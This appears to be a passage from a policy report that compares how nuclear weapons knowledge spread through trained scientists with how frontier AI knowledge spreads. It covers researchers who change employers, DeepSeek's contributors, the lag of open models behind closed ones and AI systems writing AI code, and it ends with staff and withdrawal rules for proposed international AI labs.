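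Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could help them build a bomb anyway. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. With income and industrial capacity held constant, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which would raise an annual chance of 0.20 per cent to about 0.28 per cent. The estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24.

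Energy programmes also made little clear difference to whether countries succeeded in building a bomb. Four of the nine countries with both an energy programme and a weapons programme built one, as did three of the eight with only a weapons programme. Miller counts North Korea among the eight. If it is instead counted as having had an energy programme, the success rates are 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without one. That difference is considerable, but it is not statistically significant with only 17 cases.

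Miller's results concern power stations, not all civilian cooperation, so they do not refute Fuhrmann's. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and did not try to test the effect of nuclear knowledge in general. He thought such a test would be nearly tautological, since any country that builds a bomb must have some of this knowledge. His study is therefore not evidence that training is harmless.

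Miller's explanation for the weak effect does, however, suggest an important difference between people and hardware, because other countries can cut off reactor fuel but not knowledge that scientists already have. Power reactors attract attention from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and most depend on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a government that pursued weapons could lose part of its electricity supply.

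### When the wish for a bomb comes first

The link between cooperation and weapons may also reflect reverse causation, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for training and reactors. China, for example, approved its weapons programme three months before the Soviet Union agreed to train Chinese physicists. A researcher who looked only at the agreement and the later test might conclude that cooperation had led China to want the bomb.

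Miller compared the reactors a country had in one year with whether it started a weapons programme in the next, so that a reactor begun after the weapons programme could not count as its cause. The order matters because France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started to pursue weapons. The energy programme came first in only five countries, and of these only Argentina had a power reactor in operation when it began to pursue weapons.

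However, one year is a short time in nuclear politics. A government might want a bomb, sign several cooperation agreements and spend five years training people before it takes a step that Way would count as pursuit. The agreements would then seem to have come first, even though the government signed them because it wanted a bomb. Case histories can sometimes show the real order, but only if the government's records are open, which North Korea's are not.

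Suppliers do not choose their partners at random either. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that political relationships with the recipient explained civilian help much better than concern about the spread of weapons did. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that sensitive help depended mainly on the supplier's strategic position, with little sign that money was the motive. A country with dangerous neighbours, for example, might attract help from an ally and also want a bomb for its own protection, so some of the apparent effect of the help would really be an effect of the threat.

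A better test would need some countries to lose access to training for reasons unrelated to weapons. The closure of the American government courses in 1965 does not provide such a test, because foreign students could still get much the same training at universities.

### Badly managed scientists, and scientists who leave

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has criticised much of this research, argues that trained people do not automatically help a weapons programme. His first reason, given in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), is that programmes do best when political leaders respect their scientists' professional judgement. Leaders who interfere constantly, or who value loyalty above competence, can waste a well-trained staff.

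The Chinese programme fits this argument quite well, since the party gave its nuclear scientists more freedom to work after the Soviet advisers left. North Korea, which sent many professors to labour sites in the 1970s, took far longer to test a bomb. But North Korea also had less money and for many years no plutonium, and it did eventually test one. People can easily call a programme well managed once it has produced a bomb, so a fair test would judge the management before the outcome was known.

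Hymans also argues that foreign cooperation can harm a weapons programme by drawing scientists away from it. His example is Yugoslavia, which considered building a bomb during the Cold War but, by Way's count, never seriously pursued one. According to Hymans, cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists contacts and opportunities abroad, and many of the most capable left. Yugoslavia sent 15 people to the Argonne institute, three times as many as Israel did.

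GAO learned from interviews that foreign nuclear researchers in the United States often planned to stay, so other countries could well have lost scientists too. But the loss of scientists is only part of the explanation in Yugoslavia's case. Some students did return, including one on GAO's list of successful Argonne graduates who became a senior scientist at Yugoslavia's nuclear energy institute. The country's leaders may also have lost interest in the bomb for reasons unrelated to emigration.

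Whether scientists return probably depends a good deal on what they can do at home. India had a growing research centre at Trombay and offered jobs to the graduates of its own training school. But several leading Chinese physicists returned from the West before China had much equipment, so patriotism or politics could matter more than good laboratories. A supplier cannot easily predict which of its students will go home.

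This also makes the statistical results harder to interpret. If training helps some countries build a bomb but causes others to lose their best scientists, the average effect could be small even if the effect in each country is large. Miller's results would not show this because he did not measure training.

### How much delay either one can cause

If Dennis is right that missing tacit knowledge delays a programme but is unlikely to stop it, the length of the delay matters a great deal. He thinks a government that makes the bomb a priority will be difficult to stop if it has enough time, money and civilian nuclear experience, and gives North Korea as an example. He therefore suggests that other countries try to keep a programme from acquiring skills as well as materials, to give diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

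The cases support his view that missing skills cause delay, but he does not estimate how long the delay lasts. A few months would give diplomats little time to act, while five years might outlast the government that wanted the bomb. The length would also depend on which skill was missing. Iranian engineers took perhaps weeks to learn not to assemble centrifuges with bare hands, whereas a newcomer to an American weapons laboratory needed years to become useful.

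Dennis's proposal is partly a response to how much governments rely on attacking or blocking hardware. He mentions Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor and the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iran's enrichment programme. Controlling hardware tends to delay a determined government rather than stop it. Iraq turned to enrichment after it lost its reactor. Scott Kemp, whose work Miller discusses, has shown that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time.

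Kemp's finding suggests that controlling hardware becomes less effective as a country's engineers improve. A country with few trained people might need many years to replace a reactor that its supplier withholds. Twenty years later, the same country might build one itself, as North Korea did, or find another way to make fissile material. A supplier that wants to limit a weapons programme therefore has the most influence before it has trained a generation of engineers. By the time it becomes suspicious enough to stop supplying equipment, its training may have made that equipment much easier to replace.

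## How much frontier AI knowledge is carried by people

Like nuclear programmes, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, depend on hardware, documents and skilled people. But their finished product is a computer file, many of their methods are published, and at one leading company an AI system now writes most of the code. The knowledge a researcher takes from such a company therefore differs from what a physicist took home from Dubna, and much of it probably goes out of date sooner.

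### What a rival would want

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report on how the company uses its own Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Building a model also requires advanced chips and a great deal of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

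| What the developer has | Kind | How a rival could get it | What the rival would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Hardware | Buy or rent them | The skill to run thousands of them together |
| Training data | Explicit | Collect, buy or copy it | Some sense of which data to leave out |
| Model weights | Explicit | Download them if they are public, otherwise steal them | The means to build a better model |
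| Code | Explicit | Copy it | Knowledge of the machines it was written for |
| Training methods | Explicit, but often secret | Read papers, hire staff or rediscover them | Experience of what goes wrong |
| Research judgement | Tacit | Hire people who have it, or train its own | Little, if it also has chips |

Some of the knowledge that researchers carry would be easy to write down but is kept secret. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. A researcher who leaves can explain a secret training method to a new employer in an afternoon. Research judgement takes much longer to pass on, because it includes things like sensing whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

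Knowing which ideas failed is also valuable, and papers tend to leave out the failures. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, point out that this covered only the final training run, and that outside experts estimate the true computing costs at closer to half a billion dollars. Much of the difference is presumably the price of the machines, but some of it must be earlier experiments. A former employee who remembered the failures could save a rival part of that money, much as a Soviet designer could have warned the Chinese about the layer cake.

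### Copying weights and buying chips

Nothing in nuclear work corresponds to model weights. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb but needed four years to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have suitable chips, in as many copies as the chips support. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

A model's weights do not show how the developer made them. Someone who stole the weights could train the model further, but building a better one would require data, methods and judgement that the weights do not contain. The stolen copy would also fall behind as other developers released new models.

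Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI. They are expensive, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. But they have many ordinary uses, and training does not use them up. Anthropic says that training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos.

A more important difference is that the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI published estimates for many models alongside *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They score each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many, and scores 146.

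The comparison may overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, because its model could have learned from the outputs of models that took more computing to train. Still, better methods have clearly reduced the need for chips. A skilled weapons designer can also use less plutonium, but still needs some. Knowledge and hardware can replace each other far more in AI, so a government that restricts chips has more reason to care about what people know.

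### Researchers who change employers

Anthropic's history suggests how much knowledge a group of people can take with them when they leave an organization. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, several of them on the 2020 language model GPT-3. They started Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude in March 2023. Livermore's first staff were in almost the opposite position, since they had the documents but little of the experience.

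This example does not show how much the founders' experience mattered, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper and the new company also had money, chips and other skilled recruits. The same problem arises with Fuli Luo, who worked on DeepSeek's main models and then moved to the Chinese company Xiaomi, where she came to lead its language model work. Xiaomi could have read DeepSeek's papers without hiring her. She presumably helped its staff use them, but nobody outside the company can say how much she helped.

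AI companies behave as if their staff matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was competing with Meta for the same people, so his figure may not be typical. Developers also pay staff partly in shares spread over several years, which makes it costly to leave early.

High pay shows that a few people are scarce, but not why. Meta might have wanted OpenAI's secrets, in which case a recruit's value would fall within months. Or it might have wanted good researchers who would find new methods, and their value could last for much of a career.

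### Who built DeepSeek's models

Zegart and Johnston's study of DeepSeek is the most detailed attempt to trace where a leading AI team learned its work. They looked up the 223 named contributors to five DeepSeek papers from 2024 and early 2025 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex records the institutions that authors give on their papers, which provides a rough career history. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two newer papers.

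| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Contributors | 223 | 356 |
| Contributors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (about 30%) |

More than half of the team had apparently never studied or worked outside China. Like India after the Trombay school opened, China could by then train most of its own specialists. But Zegart and Johnston describe the American contribution as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China, because most of the people with American experience returned there.

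The 49 people in the first study could have learned how to do research well in the United States, but probably few of them brought home the secret frontier methods of leading AI companies. They had links to 65 American institutions, most of them universities. The list includes Google and Intel but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Thirty-one of the 49 had an American affiliation in only one year.

Some of the records almost certainly belong to other people with the same name. The American institutions include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The study also records Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although most accounts place his education and career in China.

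A false match would usually add a foreign affiliation, so the share who never left China may be higher than the study suggests. It would also add the other person's citations, which weakens the finding that contributors with American experience were the most accomplished, with a median of 565 citations against 249 for the whole group. The catalogue can also undercount people with foreign experience, since it misses anyone who worked abroad without publishing.

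The evidence that DeepSeek relied on a small core team is more reliable, because it comes from the author lists. Thirty-one people contributed to all five papers. On the paper about R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, the company named 18 of 194 people as core contributors. The Hoover Institution update covered seven papers and again found 31 people on all of them. These are probably the same 31, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five. However, an author list can include people who have since left.

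This resembles the American weapons laboratories, where a few dozen experienced designers worked among thousands of staff. A rival that hired five of DeepSeek's core team of 31 would probably learn more than one that hired fifty of the other authors. But an author list does not show what each person knew, and some of the core team may have been there from the start without doing the most important work.

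### Papers, open weights and copied answers

Much of what DeepSeek learned was available to anyone who could read its papers. The abstract of its V2 paper, for example, describes a new design that cost 42.5 per cent less to train than the company's earlier model and needed far less memory to run. Another developer would still have to make the design work on its own machines, but it would know the idea was worth trying.

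DeepSeek also publishes its weights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, anyone can download, use and modify V4, which the company released in April 2026. Nuclear suppliers published chemistry and trained foreign students, but they did not give everyone the finished product.

A developer can also train its model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to improve six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so one company's reasoning methods improved other companies' models without anyone changing jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the White House science office has accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting American models' capabilities on a large scale, apparently by distillation. Outsiders cannot easily check this accusation,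 and the office has an interest in the rivalry with China.

Distillation is limited because a model's answers show what it can do but not how its developer trained it. A company that only copied another company's models would always be behind it. Measuring that gap is easier than working out how a company closes it.

### How far open models lag behind

Edwards and Emberson compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

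Their standard for catching up was generous. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Other comparisons give different answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model with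 the same score.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined, generous comparison, 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same tests, strict comparison, 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, 2026 | About 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | Matching GPT-4 on WeirdML, 2023–2024 | More than a year |
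| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024–2025 | 4 months, without fully catching up |

The shorter estimates of the gap between open and closed models are probably too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so public comparisons don't include those models.

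It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that when people compared the models' answers, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

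The lag measures how long a lead lasts when rivals can use every means of catching up, which on most of these estimates is less than a year. It does not show how well knowledge spreads without people, because the companies behind open models have chips and skilled staff of their own. They may also have hired people from closed developers or found the same methods independently.

### Whether AI systems now hold the skill

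If an AI system can do the work of an AI developer, some of the skill that developers used to take with them when they left is now in the model's weights. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) that the company told American regulators in a filing that the figure was above 90 per cent for September.

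Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company's index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but none of the work had reached AL5.

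These figures come from the company that sells the product they describe. The amount of code is also a poor guide to progress. Rai reports that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded after an outside review that Anthropic was developing its systems only about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The periods differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that writing code was not the main limit on progress.

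Claude is strongest when somebody else sets the goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was.

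Claude has also designed experiments. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents look for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

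Anthropic writes that its models still have large gaps in judgement, particularly in choosing goals. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Some evidence suggests that the models' judgement is improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions. The best model beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. However, in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

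CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes a disagreement among experts about AI's growing role in research. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software. The newer figures make the second view harder to hold for engineering. The question is still open for research judgement, because no company has shown that a model can choose important problems well without people.

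A model's skill can spread in ways that a person's cannot. A rival can pay to use a model that writes good code, just as a laboratory can now buy a machine that does PCR instead of hiring a highly skilled technician. Anyone who steals the model's weights also gets its skill, which does not fade without practice. This makes a departing engineer's ability to write code less valuable to a rival, but it may make their knowledge of what to ask for more valuable.

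The people who remain may also lose skills. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they resemble the experience of weapons designers who no longer tested weapons. A laboratory that had relied on AI for several years might struggle to work without it.

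Anthropic still needs people, though. Its headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai. Some of the new hires were in sales and other non-research jobs, but a company that could already replace its researchers would hardly need to grow so fast.

### How long a departing researcher's knowledge lasts

Nobody seems to have measured directly how long a departing AI researcher's knowledge stays useful. The nearest substitute is the time open models take to catch up with frontier models. If other developers match a frontier model's ability after six months anyway, a researcher who knows the secret method behind it can save a new employer only part of that time.

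The lag starts when a company releases a model, but its researchers know the method earlier. Suppose the company has used the method for a months before release, rivals catch up L months after release, and the new employer needs u months to put the method to use. The most time that a researcher can save the employer, by leaving as soon as the method works, is

S = a + L − u.

If a and u are both three months, they cancel and the saving equals the lag. That would be four to six months on Epoch AI's figures, or up to a year if the true gap is nearly twice as large, as private tests suggest. Every month the researcher waits before starting the new job reduces the saving by a month. So specific technical secrets probably stay useful for four months to a year. Some will last longer, because rivals can match a model's ability without discovering the method behind it.

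The value of a secret also depends on who receives it. Stanford HAI found four American companies almost level in March 2026, so a secret that moves between them may save very little time. A newcomer with money and chips but few experienced staff would gain far more, even from methods a year or two old, because its engineers would still have to learn how to use them. North Korea was in a similar position when it first sent people to Dubna.

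Research judgement should stay useful longer than secrets do, perhaps for years, although the evidence is thin. DeepSeek's contributors with American experience had mostly learned general research skills in universities, and these skills evidently remained useful when the methods changed. But judgement depends on practice, and a researcher who spent three years away from frontier work might misjudge new models that behave quite differently from the ones they had worked with.

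Faster progress could shorten all these periods. If a company develops its models twice as quickly, last year's methods should go out of date in about half the time. The lag has not shortened yet, and it grew slightly in Epoch AI's figures between 2025 and 2026. One reason may be that the leading companies share less than they used to. Anthropic removed many details from METR's review before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that these details, which people who worked at the company already know, might show other developers how to go faster.

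## Rules on training and departing staff, and what they could do in a joint AI lab

A joint AI lab, owned or governed by several states, would employ researchers who could later take what they learned back to their own countries. So far such labs exist only in proposals. Most proposals cover control of the model weights and chips in detail, but staff much less.

### Staff, access and withdrawal in the proposals

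*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest staff rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would go through background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and work in separate compartments. They would face prison if they broke their secrecy agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. *Taking control* (2023), another version of the plan, adds security clearances.

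Hausenloy and colleagues accept that recruiting from every country conflicts with security. They suggest that many countries could join a ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC while only a few took part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would also check its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. An ordinary member would therefore share the economic benefits but might have hardly anyone trained there.

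*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the opposite aim. It proposes an AI lab modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists and engineers would take techniques back to their home institutions, which would help member countries adopt AI. Full members would pay more and have votes and access to the most secure models, while partial members could join only less sensitive work. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the plan, has suggested that RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, could become the research hub.

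Under this plan, a member could lose its votes, access or membership for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer. But the membership rules provide no way to distinguish authorised from unauthorised transfer when the same person takes both kinds of knowledge home.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, draws on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, although private companies did the development. For AGI, Forethought suggests that a few founding members might have full access to the technology and later members less. It leaves to future work the question of how to stop dangerous technology from spreading. One reader commented on an online copy that this would be hard or impossible in a multilateral project, and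 might be reason enough not to have one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These precautions are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. The draft has no rules for researchers who leave or for a member that withdraws.

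| Proposal | What members could see | Rules for staff who leave | Rules for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Checked findings; few would join the most advanced research | Secrecy agreements and non-compete clauses | None |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Sensitive work for full members, other work for partial members | None in the membership rules | Expulsion for serious breaches; perhaps a minimum period of funding |
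| Forethought, 2025 | Everything for founders, less for others | None | None |
| Forethought, 2026 | Not specified; companies would do the work under contract | None | None |

The contract model in Forethought's proposals would probably train the fewest foreigners, since a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would choose its own staff. At the other extreme, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers that could "call home" leading researchers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, a generous count because it includes people who left those countries long ago. The plan depends on researchers taking foreign experience home, which is what a joint lab would worry about if one of its members withdrew.

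### Limiting sensitive subjects

The IAEA's 1977 rule on fellowships is the clearest nuclear example of limiting what people can study. At the end of 1976, the agency's staff began holding back requests for training in reprocessing, enrichment, heavy water production and plutonium handling if the applicant's country had not accepted inspection of the facilities that would benefit. Several countries objected that the staff had no authority to do this. The agency's Board of Governors then made the restriction official policy in September 1977.

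By then much of the training had already taken place. GAO found that 38 of the IAEA's 65 reprocessing fellowships between 1958 and 1976 were in 1975 alone. India received 14 and Argentina 12, more than any other country. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States had given IAEA fellows no training in reprocessing since 1970, but other countries continued to provide it. Italy and West Germany hosted about half of all the reprocessing fellowships.

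American officials had trouble deciding which subjects were sensitive. The Department of Energy told GAO in 1979 that it could not easily draw a firm line because sensitivity was "a matter of degree". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted clear definitions that everyone applied the same way, while State Department officials reported a wide range of views on whether to draw lines at all.

Brookhaven National Laboratory was studying how to separate isotopes with lasers, partly to gain knowledge that might later help enrich uranium. The project was unclassified and open to foreigners, although none were working on it at the time. Department of Energy officials did not consider foreign participation in laser enrichment sensitive, even though enrichment was one of the subjects the IAEA had just restricted. Companies were unsure what the rules covered. One reactor supplier reported its permanent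 foreign employees to the government, while another did not report two who were working on reprocessing.

The line would be even harder to draw in an AI lab, because safety work can also make models more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model whose workings nobody understands. The method would reduce the lab's dependence on such models, but applying it to the largest models could make them much more powerful. A rule that let foreign researchers study safety but not capabilities would not settle whether they could work on this method.

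A joint lab would probably do better with a short list of specific secrets than with a ban on whole subjects. The list might include the training methods for its newest model, its records of failed experiments and the details of its security. Reprocessing has been sensitive since the 1950s, but many AI methods lose their value within a year. The lab would have to revise the list every few months, or it would be guarding methods that competitors had already published.

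### Selecting people by country

In the late 1970s, local offices of the Department of Energy approved most foreigners who wanted to do research in American atomic laboratories, but headquarters had to approve anyone from India or South Africa. Researchers from the Soviet bloc needed approval for a particular topic and building, and the laboratories had to report on those researchers' work. GAO did not test how well these controls worked, so how much knowledge they kept from India or South Africa is unknown. The controls came late for India because it was already training its own staff.

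The special treatment of India and South Africa did not follow from their being outside the NPT. Applicants from Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and Israel, which had not joined either, went through the ordinary procedure. GAO recommended that the department consider giving preference to applicants from member countries. This would have rewarded countries for joining, but members can withdraw. GAO was concerned that Iran, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, all members, might do so after a conflict with their neighbours. North Korea, which joined later, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

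The UN Security Council has applied restrictions based on nationality more broadly. In December 2006, Resolution 1737 called on all states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. Resolution 1874 made a similar call for North Koreans in June 2009. In 2016 the Council named some of the subjects covered for North Koreans, including advanced physics, nuclear engineering and advanced computer simulation.

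These bans could make it harder for the two countries to learn new techniques, but they came too late to stop them from learning the basics of nuclear weapons. By June 2009, North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices and had been teaching nuclear physics at home for decades. It also remained a member of JINR until November 2015 despite the call to prevent specialised training, though membership alone does not show what its scientists were still doing there.

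Selection by country would work best before a joint AI lab opened, when the founders chose its member states. Afterwards, the lab could hardly refuse to employ citizens of a state that helped pay for it. Citizenship is also a poor guide to where a researcher will work in ten years. Petropoulos and colleagues warn against copying the nationality requirements of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, because a CERN for AI would need to recruit widely. A lab could still reserve its most sensitive work for citizens of some member states, but the other members would know they were paying for research they could not see.

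### Dividing the work

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project in support of their plan for compartments. They say the US military kept the project's nature secret even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is a poor example, since Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb before the first one exploded. But dividing the work did limit what other people could take away. The British mission's manual had gaps because no member had seen the whole project, though Britain still built a bomb.

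Information also passes between compartments in ordinary ways. Laboratory officials told GAO that foreigners approved for one area could learn about others at staff meetings. Once foreigners were inside the laboratory, control depended mainly on regular employees, especially supervisors. They were scientists with their own work to do, and presumably did not want to interrupt a useful discussion to check who was allowed to hear it.

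A more basic problem is that compartments protect against individuals better than against states. Suppose a lab divides its work into k equal compartments and assigns n researchers from one country to them at random, with each researcher seeing only one. The average number of compartments the country knows nothing about is

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

With ten compartments and five researchers, the country would have nobody in about six of them. With 40 researchers, it would miss 0.15 compartments on average and have about an 86 per cent chance of covering all ten. The researchers could then combine what they knew once they were home, much as the Argonne school had hoped its small groups of specialists would. The lab could prevent this by keeping each country out of certain compartments, but it would then be selecting people by nationality again.

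Compartments would also make the lab worse at its work. Research judgement comes partly from seeing how the pieces of a project affect one another, and a safety reviewer who could see only one piece might miss a dangerous combination. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could be inefficient. The lab's AI systems could weaken the compartments too, because a coding assistant with access to all the code could tell staff about parts of the project they were not supposed to know about.

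Compartments would therefore be most useful for a few facts that hardly anyone needs, such as the keys to the model weights. Applied to the research itself, they would probably delay a departing member by months and also slow the lab down.

### Keeping researchers employed

The institutes that employed former Soviet weapons scientists often could not pay them. The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv gave these scientists a reason not to look for work abroad by supporting civilian research, much of it paid for by the United States, the European Union and Japan.

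The effect of the centres is hard to measure because nobody can count the scientists who would have left without the grants. Iran still seems to have hired Danilenko. The centres also depended on cooperation from the host country. Russia left the Moscow organisation in 2015, and the organisation moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

A joint AI lab would have a different problem, because its former researchers could easily find other work. The lab would compete with companies that can pay far more than most governments, so Petropoulos and colleagues want a legal structure that allows competitive salaries. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of a single site. A researcher with family in another country might then be able to transfer to a laboratory there instead of taking the lab's methods to a new employer.

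Grants for such jobs would also keep researchers' skills up to date, since research judgement fades without practice. This would not matter much while their country remained a member, but if it withdrew, it would have a group of researchers whose skills the lab had paid to maintain.

### Contracts and secrecy laws

Secrecy laws can deter people from passing on information, but they do little once someone has done so. Britain jailed Fuchs in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its copy of the American bomb, and the Dutch authorities prosecuted Khan years after he had taken URENCO's drawings to Pakistan. The British mission left its records at Los Alamos as agreed, but its members still remembered what the records contained.

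Contracts could be more effective in AI than in nuclear work because specific technical secrets in AI probably stay useful for only four months to a year. A contract that required departing researchers to wait a year before starting a new job would therefore remove most or all of the advantage they could bring to it.

But a waiting period would do little about research judgement, which can stay useful for years. Courts would also have to enforce it, and those in California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses. Some good researchers would decline a job that might leave them unable to work for a year afterwards. The lab could pay them during the wait, but a permanent ban like MAGIC's would be much harder to make acceptable.

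The greatest weakness of the contract is that a researcher's home government would have to help enforce it. A member government would have good reason to do so, but after withdrawing it could release its citizens from their promises or order them to help a national project. A contract is therefore most useful against a researcher who joins a private company and least useful when a state withdraws and takes its researchers with it.

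### A member that leaves after five years

If a member left a joint lab after five years and 40 researchers from that country returned home, the lab could cancel their accounts and take back their computers. If it had encrypted the model weights as in Forethought's draft, the departing state would hold one part out of nine, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt the model. The lab would still need to divide the weights again among the remaining members and revoke the departing government's access to the kill switches.

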